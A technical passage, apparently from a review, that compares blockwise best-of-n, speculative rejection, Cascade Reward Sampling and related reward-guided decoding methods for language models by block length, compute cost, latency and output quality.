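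Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a compromise that decides separately for each prompt how far to trust high scores. The program scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and looks at how the highest ones are spread. If high scores are very rare, it selects aggressively so as not to miss them. If many responses crowd near the maximum, it selects more gently, because differences among them are more likely to be errors. Each response r is then drawn with probability proportional to

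[ 1 + (α − 1) · score(r)/λ ]^( 1/(α − 1) )

where λ sets the overall strength and α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the rule becomes soft best-of-n. At α = 2 the weight grows only linearly with the score. Take two responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and λ = 0.1. The aggressive end favours the first by 55 to 1, while the gentle end favours it by only 1.7 to 1.

Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 drafts on three sets of mathematics and science questions and on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. As n grew, the true quality of answers from hard and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while their scores kept rising. The linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak quality than the linear rule and largely kept its gains. On AlpacaFarm, however, the "true" quality was also a reward model's score.

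### What carries over to blocks

These three 2026 papers study complete responses and vary the number of drafts. None varies block length, so they can't show at what length quality starts to fall.

The mechanism does carry over, because every round of blockwise selection is another chance to pick something the scorer overrates. Suppose a 128-token response consists of 16 pieces of eight tokens, and each piece has a 1% chance of containing a phrase that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose also that the candidate with the most such phrases always wins. With 16 candidates per round, the final response contains this many on average:

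| Block length | Overrated phrases per response |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.16 |
| 128 (ordinary best-of-16) | 1.1 |
| 32 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.4 |

Best-of-16 selects one complete draft, so the response contains only the phrases overrated by the reward model that happen to be in that draft. Blockwise sampling can select another such phrase in every round. At a fixed n, shorter blocks therefore make this kind of over-optimisation worse. This may not hold at a fixed KL divergence, because whole-response selection would then use far more drafts and also select more of these phrases.

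Sriraman and Block's guarantee is harder to apply to blockwise selection. It depends on how often the reward model misorders two typical responses from the base model, and in the toy model above that error rate rises from 9% for complete responses to 35% for five-token blocks. It also assumes that the candidates are typical of what the reward model was tested on. This holds in the first round, but by the tenth, nine rounds of selection have pushed the text away from the base model's usual output, and the reward model may score its continuations less accurately.

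The adaptive rule is harder to use with blockwise methods, which often draw only four to 16 candidates per round. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of how the high scores are spread becomes noisy with fewer than 50 samples. Schweisthal and colleagues' estimator would also need changes, because it relies on how a complete response ranks among other complete drafts. Their approach of tuning against known quality needs no such formula, but it requires generating responses at several block lengths and grading them by hand or against an answer key.

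## What does each block length cost?

A response of T tokens, built in blocks of B tokens, takes T/B rounds. In each round the base model writes n blocks and the scorer rates n candidates. The totals are

generated tokens = (T/B) · n · B = n · T

scorer calls = (T/B) · n

Shorter blocks require more scorer calls but about the same number of generated tokens. With four candidates per block, a 128-token response takes about 512 generated tokens whether the program selects once or sixteen times, but the number of scorer calls rises from 4 to 64.

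Shorter blocks reduce the amount of generated text only if they allow a smaller n. In the length test by Mudgal and colleagues, six candidates per block matched best-of-50, which means 88% less generated text for responses of equal length. Six candidates per block also require fewer scorer calls if the response has no more than eight blocks, at most 48 compared with 50 for best-of-50.

The first formula overstates the work for very short blocks. All the candidates in a round continue the same text, so the base model needs to compute the probabilities for their first token only once, and the program can draw from them n times. This saves about 2% of the base model's work with 32-token blocks, and reduces its predictions from 512 to 128 with single-token blocks.

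### What the scorer has to read

To rate a candidate, the scorer needs the prompt, the accepted text and the new block. A simple program sends all of this on every call, so in the last round of a 128-token response with 8-token blocks, the scorer processes the prompt and 120 accepted response tokens to rate eight new ones.

Storing earlier computation avoids the repetition. Nearly all these models are transformers, which compute sets of numbers called keys and values for each token and use them when processing other tokens. If a model processes text strictly from left to right, new text never changes the keys and values of old text. The program can therefore store them in a key-value cache and process only the new block. After each round, it keeps the selected block's entries and deletes those of the rejected blocks.

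For a prompt of P tokens, the scorer reads

without a cache: n · [ P · T/B + T · (T/B + 1)/2 ]

with a cache: P + n · T

The first formula sums the text length over the rounds, counting the prompt plus B response tokens in round one, the prompt plus 2B in round two, and so on. The table shows the result for four candidates, a 128-token response and a 100-token prompt.

| Block length | Rounds | Scorer calls | Tokens read without a cache | Tokens read with a cache |
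|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 4 | 912 | 612 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 | 2,880 | 612 |
| 8 | 16 | 64 | 10,752 | 612 |
| 1 | 128 | 512 | 84,224 | 612 |

Caching matters more when the prompt is long. With a 2,000-token prompt and 8-token blocks, the scorer processes 132,352 tokens without a cache and 2,512 with one.

Some scorers can't use a cache in this way. The DeBERTa reward model that Quamar and colleagues used reads text in both directions, so each new block changes the computation for everything before it. Rereading the text still takes relatively little arithmetic because the model is small. It has about 0.3 billion parameters, against 8 billion for their base model, and the arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Reading 10,752 tokens with the reward model takes about as much arithmetic as processing 400 with the base model, which is less than the 512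 tokens the base model generates anyway.

Published estimates of computation often assume a cache. Qiu and colleagues assume that the scorer uses as much arithmetic per token as the base model and that both reuse stored keys and values. Under these assumptions, TreeBoN's computation depends only on the number of candidates and the maximum length, so adding layers doesn't increase it. They calculated from this formula that eight candidates need about 6% of the computation that 128 need, but they did not measure running time.

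*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) timed two scorers on competition mathematics. One used a cache, and the other was a process reward model that ran all 7 billion parameters over the text for each intermediate answer. The process reward model added substantially more delay, but the two scorers differ in more than caching, so the gap can't all be attributed to the cache.

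### Waiting for the first words and the last

Total computation determines how many users a machine can serve, but not how long each user waits, because a graphics processor can generate several candidates at once. For every token, the processor fetches the model's weights from memory, and with few candidates this takes longer than the arithmetic. All the candidates can share one fetch, so generating twenty can take little longer than generating four. Sun and colleagues note that the waiting time for best-of-n hardly depends on n if there is enough hardware to run all the candidates in parallel.

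Write g for the time to add one token to every candidate and s for the time to score one round. Then

wait for the first text = B · g + s

wait for the whole response = T · g + (T/B) · s

The next table assumes 20 milliseconds for g and 50 for s. Both numbers are invented, and s would grow with the length of the text if the scorer had no cache.

| Block length | First text (seconds) | Whole 128-token response (seconds) |
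|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 8.96 |

Going from one block to four cuts the wait for the first text by almost three quarters and increases the total time by 6%. Going from 8-token blocks to single tokens cuts the wait by another 0.14 seconds but adds 5.6 seconds to the total time. Mudgal and colleagues say blockwise best-of-n has similar throughput to best-of-n at the same n. On these numbers, that is true for 32-token blocks but not for single tokens.

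Short blocks also need less memory. Best-of-n stores keys and values for n complete drafts, whereas the blockwise method stores the accepted text once, plus n short blocks. For a 1,000-token response with 16 candidates and a 100-token prompt, best-of-n stores up to 16,100 tokens, while the blockwise method with 20-token blocks stores at most 1,400. In Llama 3 8B, these take about 2.1 and 0.2 gigabytes, not counting the scorer's own cache. The saved memory can be used for more candidates or more users.

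### Twenty drafts against forty segments

Li and colleagues counted model calls and measured time for several methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, with responses of up to 128 tokens. A model call here is one pass through the base model, which produces one token. The call counts are per response, for LLaMA 7B, and the times are for 100 responses. In their Cascade Reward Sampling, the base model writes one segment at a time, and the program accepts it or samples another.

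| Method | Model calls | Scorer calls | Minutes, LLaMA 7B | Minutes, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 | 236.7 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 | 244.3 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 | 63.4 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 833 | 39 | 75.8 | 48.4 |

The top two rows match the cost model. Generating 20 drafts of 128 tokens takes 2,560 model calls, and scoring 40 possible tokens at each of 128 positions takes 5,120 scorer calls. The two methods took almost the same time, although one uses whole drafts as blocks and the other uses single tokens.

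Li and colleagues report that their method takes about 70% less time than best-of-n. Compared with TreeBoN, which also works in blocks, it took 21% less time on LLaMA and 24% less on Mistral. On LLaMA it made only 3% fewer calls than TreeBoN, which at the speeds the table implies accounts for roughly an eighth of the time saved. The rest must come from something else, such as slower code or a more compute-intensive scorer in the TreeBoN runs.

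The comparison with best-of-n also depends on how the drafts were run. Best-of-20 and Cascade Reward Sampling both took about 55 milliseconds per generated token, which suggests that neither gained much from generating candidates in parallel. If all twenty drafts ran together and each step still took 55 milliseconds, best-of-20 would finish a response in about 7 seconds. Cascade Reward Sampling takes 45 seconds and can't easily be sped up the same way, because it tests one segment before deciding whether to draw another. The 70% is a fair measure of computation saved, but a user with a large enough processor might get the best-of-20 answer sooner. Serving several prompts together would use the hardware better, though segments of varying length make this awkward.

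In 2025, Rashid and colleagues timed Cascade Reward Sampling again, on smaller models. It took 17 minutes to generate 100 summaries, compared with 32 for token-by-token guidance with an ordinary reward model. For 50 dialogue responses, it took 20 minutes compared with 26. These reductions of 47% and 23% are smaller than the 68% in the table above, at least partly because the token-by-token method scored only 10 candidates per position instead of 40. Rashid and colleagues did not time best-of-n.

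Their own scorer, which rates every possible next token in one call, took 5 minutes on either task. Decoding with it took 53 model calls and 53 scorer calls per summary, compared with 305 and 33 for Cascade Reward Sampling. A block length of one therefore takes little compute with such a scorer. This method doesn't extend to longer blocks, because a scorer can output one number for each of 50,000 tokens but not for each of the 2.5 billion possible pairs.

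### Measurements on current serving software

Most recent timings come from mathematics, where the program searches over reasoning steps and a process reward model scores them. Steps vary in length, so candidates that finish early wait for the longest one before selection can begin. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured this wait on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor. With four or eight candidates and one request at a time, the median wait was roughly 20% to 55% of total run time, and it was higher on harder problems.

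Fixed-length blocks avoid most of this loss. All candidates reach token B at the same step, except those that end the response early. Generation still has to pause for scoring. In one of Jeong and colleagues' tests, with a base model and a scorer of 7 billion parameters each, generation took 2.3 times as long as scoring. Scheduling, converting text into the scorer's format and similar tasks took another 7% of the run. Scoring thus took about 28%, which is the most time a faster scorer could have saved. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scoring less often reduced the time spent in both the base model and the scorer.

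Small scoring jobs waste capacity even with a cache. Jeong and colleagues found that their scorers processed more tokens per second as the jobs grew, up to about 2,048 tokens. Four candidates with 8-token blocks give a cached scorer only 32 new tokens per round, so short blocks take more time than the constant 612 tokens in the earlier table would suggest. A busy server can reach 2,048 tokens by scoring blocks from 64 users together. Jeong and colleagues' system combines scoring jobs from different requests this way, which raised throughput by 9% with four candidates and 14% with eight. But when the system held jobs back until it had 4,096 tokens to score, throughput was lower than without combining jobs.

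Another way to use idle time is to let candidates that finish early start their next step before the scores arrive. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*, did this on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They also grouped candidates that share an opening, so the cache could serve them together, and gave the base model most of the cache memory. The scorer reached 80% of its top speed with under 1 gigabyte of cache, while the base model needed five to ten times as much. These changes cut waiting time by 38% to 68% compared with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

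Starting early works less well on a busy machine, because much of the extra text belongs to candidates that the program later discards. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, the simple version made two to three times as many scorer calls and was slower than ordinary search when more than eight requests ran at once. They improved it by stopping candidates as soon as they could no longer be selected and by computing identical openings only once. In each step, 25% to 50% of the tokens were common to several candidates, so the count nT can considerably overstate the base model's work. With these changes and the collected scoring jobs, the system had 1.4 to 1.5 times the throughput of ordinary search on the MATH problems with eight candidates.

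Neither system was tested with different fixed block lengths or timed on dialogue. The results show which kinds of overhead to look for, but finding the best block length for a given chat service would require measurements on that service.

### Dropping weak drafts without committing to a block

The pruning method from the first section, speculative rejection, saves computation in a different way. Sun and colleagues start with far more drafts than the processor could finish. Memory use grows with every token, and when memory is nearly full, the program scores all the drafts and stops a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. The others continue until memory fills up again. Memory use determines when the drafts are scored, so no one has to choose a block length.

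Suppose a processor can store 16,384 response tokens, enough for 128 complete drafts of 128 tokens. The program starts with 1,024 drafts and repeatedly drops half of the remaining drafts.

| Tokens written per draft | Drafts in memory | Drafts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 32 | 512 | 256 |
| 64 | 256 | 128 |
| 128 | 128 | 1 |

The base model generates 40,960 tokens in total, compared with 131,072 for ordinary best-of-1,024. The program makes 1,920 scorer calls instead of 1,024. If the scores of the partial drafts are good enough, it still selects the same draft.

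Speculative rejection never branches from a promising draft, so its final answer is always one of the original 1,024 drafts and can't score higher than the answer from ordinary best-of-1,024. Blockwise best-of-n can assemble a response that isn't among those drafts. In the first section's ten-block example, it produced a fully good response 52% of the time by generating 800 tokens. Among 1,024 complete drafts, at least one is fully good 63% of the time, but generating just the first 20 tokens of every draft takes 20,480 tokens.

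In return, speculative rejection tolerates a poor scorer better. A promising draft survives a round if it scores in the top half, whereas blockwise best-of-n discards it unless it comes first. Speculative rejection's drift from the base model also has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Choosing one of 1,024 drafts can make a response at most 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base model, so the KL divergence is at most ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats. For blockwise best-of-n with four candidates and 8-token blocks, the bound is 10.2 nats over the same 128 tokens. But with speculative rejection, users see nothing until the end, because the winning draft isn't chosen until then.

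Speculative rejection replaces block length with a different setting to tune, the share of drafts to drop. Sun and colleagues found that dropping fewer drafts each time raised final scores but took slightly longer. They dropped half the drafts each time when comparing the method with best-of-120, the largest best-of-n that fitted on one Nvidia H100. Averaged over three base models, GPT-4 Turbo preferred speculative rejection to best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons, and best-of-3,840 to best-of-120 in 63%. Results varied by model, with best-of-3,840 ahead of speculative rejection on Mistral 7B (76% to 69%) but behind on Llama 3 8B (59% to 74%). The gain from speculative rejection was smallest on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose shorter responses left less time for memory to fill up and trigger a rejection.

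Sun and colleagues' claim that best-of-n needs 16 to 32 processors to match speculative rejection on one also reflects a difference in software. They ran speculative rejection on a purpose-built system that managed memory closely, but ran best-of-n with the standard generation function of a popular library. They acknowledge that this function's efficiency varies between models and that it handled Mistral 7B poorly.

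## Should a block end at a fixed length, at a sentence or where the model is uncertain?

Blocks of a fixed length, such as 20 tokens, can end anywhere in the text, even in the middle of a word. A program can instead end blocks at a boundary such as a full stop or blank line, or where the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

Where a block ends matters partly because a reward model may judge a complete thought more accurately than a fragment, as Li and colleagues argue for their method, Cascade Reward Sampling. It also determines where the next candidates begin to differ. If every candidate has to begin by finishing the word "windowsill", the program wastes the first tokens of each on identical text.

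### Measuring uncertainty

Cascade Reward Sampling measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next token:

H = −Σ p(z) · ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the base model's probability for token z, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability. When N tokens are equally likely, it is ln N, so an entropy of H means about as much uncertainty as an even choice among exp(H) tokens.

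Suppose the basil answer has reached "Put the pot on a sunny window", and the base model gives "sill" a probability of 0.97, "ledge" 0.02 and "box" 0.01. The entropy is

0.97 · 0.03 + 0.02 · 3.91 + 0.01 · 4.61 = 0.15 nats

At the start of the next sentence, twelve tokens might be equally likely, among them "Water", "Turn" and "Basil", giving an entropy of ln 12, or 2.48 nats. Two independent draws would agree 94% of the time at the first position and 8% of the time here, so candidates that start here are much more likely to differ.

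Cascade Reward Sampling ends a block when the entropy of the model's next-token distribution reaches a set threshold. Li and colleagues used thresholds of 2.0 nats for Mistral 7B and 3.0 for LLaMA 7B, equivalent to an even choice among about 7 and 20 tokens respectively. The sentence start in the example would begin a new block at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. They advise adjusting the threshold until each response has five to ten blocks, which is an average of 13 to 26 tokens per block for their 128-token responses. A cap of, for example, 32 tokens ends any block in which the entropy stays below the threshold for that long.

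The method relies on an earlier finding that language models tend to be confident within a unit of meaning and less confident at its first token. Li and colleagues considered two other measures of uncertainty but chose entropy because it marked only a few points in an example sentence, which is weak support for the choice.

High entropy doesn't always mean that the next word will affect the answer. After "Put the pot on a", the probability may be spread over "sunny", "bright", "warm" and "light", all of which lead to the same advice. *RREDCoT* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, warns of this problem with synonyms. It first splits a text at generic markers such as line breaks, then merges the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. Merging needs a finished text, so a decoding program couldn't apply it directly. In blockwise selection,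 choosing between synonyms adds drift from the base model and hardly any reward.

### Accepting one block at a time

Cascade Reward Sampling also changes how the program selects blocks. The program samples a single block, scores the response with that block added, and either keeps the block or discards it and samples another from the same point. It keeps the block with probability

min( 1, exp( (s − τ)/β ) )

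where s is the score, τ is the current reward threshold and β controls the tolerance for low scores. A block that scores at or above the threshold always stays. A lower-scoring block has a chance that shrinks as the gap grows.

The threshold rises along the response:

τ(t) = τ₀ + (t/L) · (r* − τ₀)

Here t is the number of response tokens including the new block, L is the maximum length, and r* is the reward goal for the complete response. The starting value τ₀ lies halfway between r* and the reward model's score for the prompt alone. The threshold rises because the reward model tends to give longer partial responses higher scores. Li and colleagues start the threshold well above the prompt's score because they consider early blocks more important.

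Suppose the prompt alone scores 3 and the goal is 9, the value they used for Mistral. The threshold starts at 6 and reaches 6.75 after 32 of the 128 tokens. With their β of 0.7, three invented candidates that end there would have these chances:

| Advice in the candidate block | Score | Score minus threshold | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sunny windowsill | 7.20 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Daily watering | 6.05 | −0.70 | 37% |
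| The fridge | 3.95 | −2.80 | 2% |

To decide whether to keep the watering block, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.52, the program discards the block, because 0.52 is above the acceptance probability of 0.37. After 96 tokens the threshold would be 8.25, and a block with the same score of 6.05 would have only a 4% chance of being accepted.

If the base model writes the three kinds of block equally often, the program takes 2.2 draws on average and chooses the windowsill advice 72% of the time. Best-of-3 would choose that advice 70% of the time but always take three draws. Sampling one block at a time therefore generates less text when a good block comes early.

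The acceptance rule depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order, so switching to another reward model may require a new goal and a new β. The acceptance rule also treats all blocks above the threshold the same. With a threshold of 6.75, it accepts a block that scores 7 as readily as one that scores 12, whereas best-of-n would always keep the 12 if both were among its candidates.

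The basic rule sets no limit on the number of draws, so sampling can take a lot of computation if the base model rarely reaches the threshold. Quamar and colleagues describe a common remedy: stop after a fixed number of draws and keep the best candidate. They note that as β approaches zero, the program rejects every block below the threshold. If no candidate reaches it, the method becomes blockwise best-of-n, with n equal to the maximum number of draws.

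The rule is based on exact rejection sampling, which would select each block with probability proportional to p · exp(s/β), where p is the block's base probability. Exact sampling requires a threshold at least as high as the best possible score. That score is unknown, and a threshold that high would make acceptance very rare. A lower threshold requires fewer samples but makes the result less exact. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the Mistral responses averaged a reward of 12.17 although the goal was 9, so many of the final blocks must have scored above the threshold, where the rule no longer favours higher scores.

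The number of draws limits how far the output can drift from the base model. If the program accepts a share A of candidates at a given point, no block can become more than 1/A times as likely as it was under the base model, so the KL divergence of that selection is at most ln(1/A). The same Mistral test took 568 model calls per response, or about 4.4 draws per block if the responses used all 128 tokens. That gives a bound of about 1.5 nats per block and 10 nats for the whole response, close to the limit that Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons.

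### Tuning the acceptance rule

When Li and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B, accepting only blocks at or above the threshold gave an average reward of 9.01, compared with 8.71 for the probabilistic rule. But it took 1,090 model calls per response instead of 744, so they recommend the probabilistic rule.

Too much tolerance is also a problem. At β = 2, the average reward fell to 3.50, yet the program still made 1,083 model calls. This is probably because the program accepted weak early blocks and the text then stayed far below the rising threshold. At this setting, a block five points below the threshold has only an 8% chance of acceptance, so it takes about twelve such draws to get one accepted.

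At the other end, β = 0.1 is almost the same as the strict rule, but it gave a lower reward (7.85) with more model calls (1,805). These two results are hard to reconcile, so a difference of about one point of reward between settings may not mean much. Raising the goal didn't reliably increase the reward either. At β = 0.7, the average reward rose from 8.08 to 8.71 when the goal went from 8.0 to 8.5, then fell to 8.48 at a goal of 9.0, while model calls kept rising.

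### Full stops against uncertain tokens

Li and colleagues compared their entropy-based cuts with a simpler rule that ends each block at a full stop. Both versions used Mistral 7B and the same acceptance method on Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Where a block ends | Reward | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating | Model calls | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an uncertain token | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29.4 |
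| At a full stop | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 | 39.4 |

Ending blocks at full stops gave slightly better results than entropy-based cuts on every measure of quality, but it took 55% more model calls. The test therefore can't show which rule is better for a given amount of computation. With the same number of calls, entropy-based cuts could use a stricter threshold, which might or might not make up the difference in quality.

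Li and colleagues suggest that entropy-based cuts are more efficient because they produce shorter blocks. Judging by their figures, sampling fewer candidates appears to be a larger cause. Dividing model calls by scorer calls gives the average length of a candidate, which is 19.3 tokens with entropy-based cuts and 22.3 with full stops. Candidates were thus 16% longer with full stops, but the program also sampled 34% more of them. If both rules produced responses of the same length, the full-stop version tried about 55% more candidates for each block it kept. That extra selection could account for its higher reward, even if full stops are no better as places to cut.

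The comparison weakens the case for measuring entropy. A program can detect a full stop without the base model's token probabilities, which many online services don't provide in full. Ending blocks at sentences still requires a length cap, because a list or a piece of code may run for a long time without a full stop.

### Variable blocks in a batch

Serving software usually generates several responses together, and blocks of different lengths make this harder. One response may be ready for scoring after 8 tokens and another after 30. Li and colleagues tried averaging the entropy over all the responses in the batch and ending their blocks together when the average reaches the threshold.

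Averaging entropy across responses can miss points where a single response is uncertain. Suppose four responses have next-token entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.5 nats. The average is 1.1, below Mistral's threshold of 2.0, so the fourth response continues past a point where its own entropy would have ended the block. One very uncertain response can also raise the average above the threshold and end the block while the others are in mid-phrase.

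| Responses per batch | Reward | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 |
| 2 | 10.78 | 7.41 | 8.01 | 583 |
| 4 | 9.74 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 927 |

With four responses per batch, the reward fell by 2.43 points and the number of model calls rose by 63%. The ratings fell much less. Li and colleagues suggest using software that adjusts the batch at every token and removes responses as they finish, which would reduce wasted work but could make memory use unpredictable.

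Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, use the batching problem to argue for fixed blocks. Like Cascade Reward Sampling, their method accepts or rejects one block at a time, but it ends each block after a set number of tokens, so all responses in a batch reach the scorer together. When blocks are cut by entropy, the whole batch has to wait for its longest block. If one block in ten runs to a 32-token cap, 99.9% of rounds with a batch of 64 will include at least one such block and last 32 tokens, even if most blocks are much shorter.

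Fixed blocks also guarantee a check every 15 or 30 tokens, which matters when the model makes a mistake with high confidence. A model that invents a reference, for example, may give each invented token a high probability. The entropy then stays low, and a program that ends blocks only where the model is uncertain generates the whole passage before checking it. However, a length cap on entropy-based blocks gives a similar guarantee, and an earlier check helps only if the scorer gives the mistake a low score. A reward model trained on human preferences may not do so for a false reference.

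### How well do fixed blocks perform?

For their harmlessness and sentiment tests, Quamar and colleagues generated up to 128 tokens in four 32-token blocks, with at most 20 candidates per block. If every block used all 20, the base model would generate 2,560 tokens, the same as best-of-20. The abstract of *STARS* reports win rates up to 14.9 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, and up to 4.3 points higher than DPO. It describes the method only as "highly competitive" with best-of-n, so the abstract gives no evidence that rejecting fixed blocks beats choosing among complete drafts with the same computation.

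A later version compares fixed blocks with Cascade Reward Sampling on 300 dialogue prompts. In the main quality test, GPT-4o compared each method's responses with unguided ones. With LLaMA 7B, Cascade Reward Sampling won 64.5% of comparisons and fixed blocks won 60.2%. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 69.8% and 64.5%. With 300 prompts, each gap could be due to chance, but both favour entropy-based cuts. GPT-4o was asked only which response was less harmful, so the test provides little evidence about helpfulness.

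A separate test measured speed with 64 responses per batch:

| Method | Win rate against unguided sampling | Average block length | Tokens discarded per rejection | Accepted tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | 50.0% | – | – | 210.0 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 51.5% | 18.4 | 45.2 | 120.5 |
| Fixed 15-token blocks | 51.2% | 15 | 15.0 | 185.0 |
| Fixed 30-token blocks | 50.8% | 30 | 30.0 | 195.0 |

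Fixed 15-token blocks were 54% faster than Cascade Reward Sampling. However, none of the guided methods was measurably better than unguided sampling, since each win rate has a sampling error of nearly 3 points. The similar win rates don't show that fixed blocks preserve the benefit of guidance, because guidance had hardly any benefit in this test.

The speeds suggest this is because the program discarded few blocks. They are based on accepted tokens only, but the time includes generating and scoring discarded blocks. With 15-token blocks, the program still accepted tokens at 88% of the unguided rate. If guided generation produced tokens, including discarded ones, no faster than unguided generation, the program must have accepted at least 88% of candidates, so it averaged fewer than 1.14 draws per block. Li and colleagues' Mistral runs needed about 4.4. Stricter selection would slow down fixed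 blocks too, and the test doesn't show how much of their speed advantage would remain.

The 45.2 tokens discarded per rejection also exceed the 32-token cap that Li and colleagues suggest. Unless a single rejection covered several blocks, the comparison must have used a longer cap or none. A 32-token cap would have reduced both the discarded tokens and the waiting. Software can also reduce the waiting by letting some responses continue while it scores others, as Jeong and colleagues' serving system does. The result still shows that entropy-based cuts can be slow in a simple batched program.

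### Natural breaks in blockwise best-of-5

Shen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of places to cut. Their program always samples five candidates per block and keeps the highest-scoring one, so the base model generates about five times the length of the final response wherever the blocks end. On competition mathematics problems, they compared blank lines, which usually separate reasoning steps, with two fixed lengths:

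| Where a block ends | Blocks per solution | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| At a blank line | 7.2 | 79.9% |
| After 128 tokens | 4.9 | 77.2% |
| After 64 tokens | 9.3 | 73.0% |

The same base model solved 68.5% without guidance. The block counts for both fixed lengths suggest that solutions were about 560 tokens long. If solutions split at blank lines were also that long, their blocks averaged nearly 80 tokens, which is between the two fixed lengths. If only block length mattered, accuracy with blank lines should then have been between 73.0% and 77.2%. It was higher than both, so where blocks end seems to matter.

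Cutting at blank lines leads 128-token blocks by only 2.7 points on 500 problems, which could be partly chance. Its lead over 64-token blocks is harder to attribute to chance. Shen and colleagues also tested cutting at blank lines but picking a candidate at random, rather than by score, in half the rounds. This still solved 75.0% of the problems, more than 64-token blocks did when every choice was made by score.

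Some of this advantage probably comes from training the scorer only on complete reasoning steps. A scorer trained on arbitrary fragments might have narrowed the gap. The result supports ending blocks at the points where the scorer was trained to score, which may not be blank lines for other scorers.

For general questions, where responses have no fixed steps, they selected blocks with a reward model for helpfulness and measured honesty and truthfulness with separate reward models.

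| Where a block ends | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a sentence or paragraph break | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| At a sentence end only | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.253 |
| At a paragraph break only | 0.646 | 0.378 | 0.240 |

Ending blocks at both sentence ends and paragraph breaks gave the highest scores on all three measures. Its gain in helpfulness over sentence ends alone is about the size of the variation between runs, but the other two gains are larger. Paragraph breaks also end blocks after headings and list items that have no full stop, which may be why adding them helped. All three rules improved on the unguided model, which scored 0.575, 0.304 and 0.190.

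How the program joins the blocks can matter more than where it cuts them. After each block, some programs convert the accepted tokens back into text and send the whole text to the base model again. This can change how the text divides into tokens, especially around spaces, and so change what the model writes next. When Shen and colleagues generated responses this way without any guidance, the helpfulness score fell from 0.580 to 0.469. Carrying the stored keys and values forward gave 0.575. The loss from rejoining text was about four times the largest difference between their cutting rules. In mathematics, rejoining the text made little difference. Fixed-length blocks may be especially prone to this problem because they can end inside a word.

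### Using the scorer only at uncertain tokens

A program can also use uncertainty to decide where to choose between candidates, and let the base model write normally everywhere else. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics and programming. It measures confidence by the probability of the token that the base model wrote, and sets the threshold so that the least confident 2% of tokens end a step. Each step ends just after its uncertain token, rather than just before it as in Cascade Reward Sampling, so the scorer rates the text as soon as that token is written.

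Low-confidence points look quite different from ordinary step boundaries. In the mathematics data, line breaks made up only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens. Mathematical expressions contained 3.9% of all tokens but 21% of the low-confidence ones, and conjunctions accounted for another 29%. An uncertain point can still come right after a line break, because the break may be easy to predict while the "so" or "then" that follows is not. In the programming data, 80% of the low-confidence tokens were in comments, mostly ones that planned the next lines of code.

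Liu and colleagues trained a process reward model on these steps and used it to guide generation. The base model writes the most likely token at each position until that token's probability falls below the threshold. The reward model then rates several of the most likely tokens, and the program keeps the highest-rated one. In effect, the method uses a block length of one token at a few positions and makes no selection in between.

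| Base model and test set | Without guidance | With the AdaptiveStep scorer | With two other process reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral, GSM8K | 77.1% | 79.5% | 75.7%, 75.1% |
| MetaMath-Llama, GSM8K | 81.8% | 83.5% | 81.7%, 81.6% |
| MetaMath-Mistral, MATH500 | 25.0% | 28.6% | 27.6%, 27.8% |
| MetaMath-Llama, MATH500 | 38.8% | 42.0% | 41.0%, 38.6% |

The gains are modest but consistent and take few scorer calls. The other two scorers slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, perhaps because they were trained on coarser steps but had to rate single tokens mid-step. Training at uncertain tokens is only one of several differences between the scorers, so the table doesn't isolate its effect.

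The paper also tests whether scores are more reliable at uncertain points, by choosing among 64 finished solutions. Moving the scoring from low-confidence tokens to five random positions changed accuracy from 90.5% to 90.2% with one AdaptiveStep scorer and from 85.8% to 87.0% with another. For these scorers, uncertain points were no easier to judge than random ones. If branching at uncertain points helps, it is more likely because the candidates differ in useful ways. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly by branching at random positions during generation.

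Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* that branching where the model is uncertain produces more useful candidates. They examined 50 high-entropy spikes in a model's solutions and found that 39 led to a flawed step. Their method modifies a beam search over reasoning steps. As the model writes the next step of each surviving solution, the program checks the entropy at every token. If the entropy stays below a threshold, the program keeps that single continuation. Otherwise, it goes back to the first uncertain token and samples several continuations from there. A process reward model then scores all the candidates.

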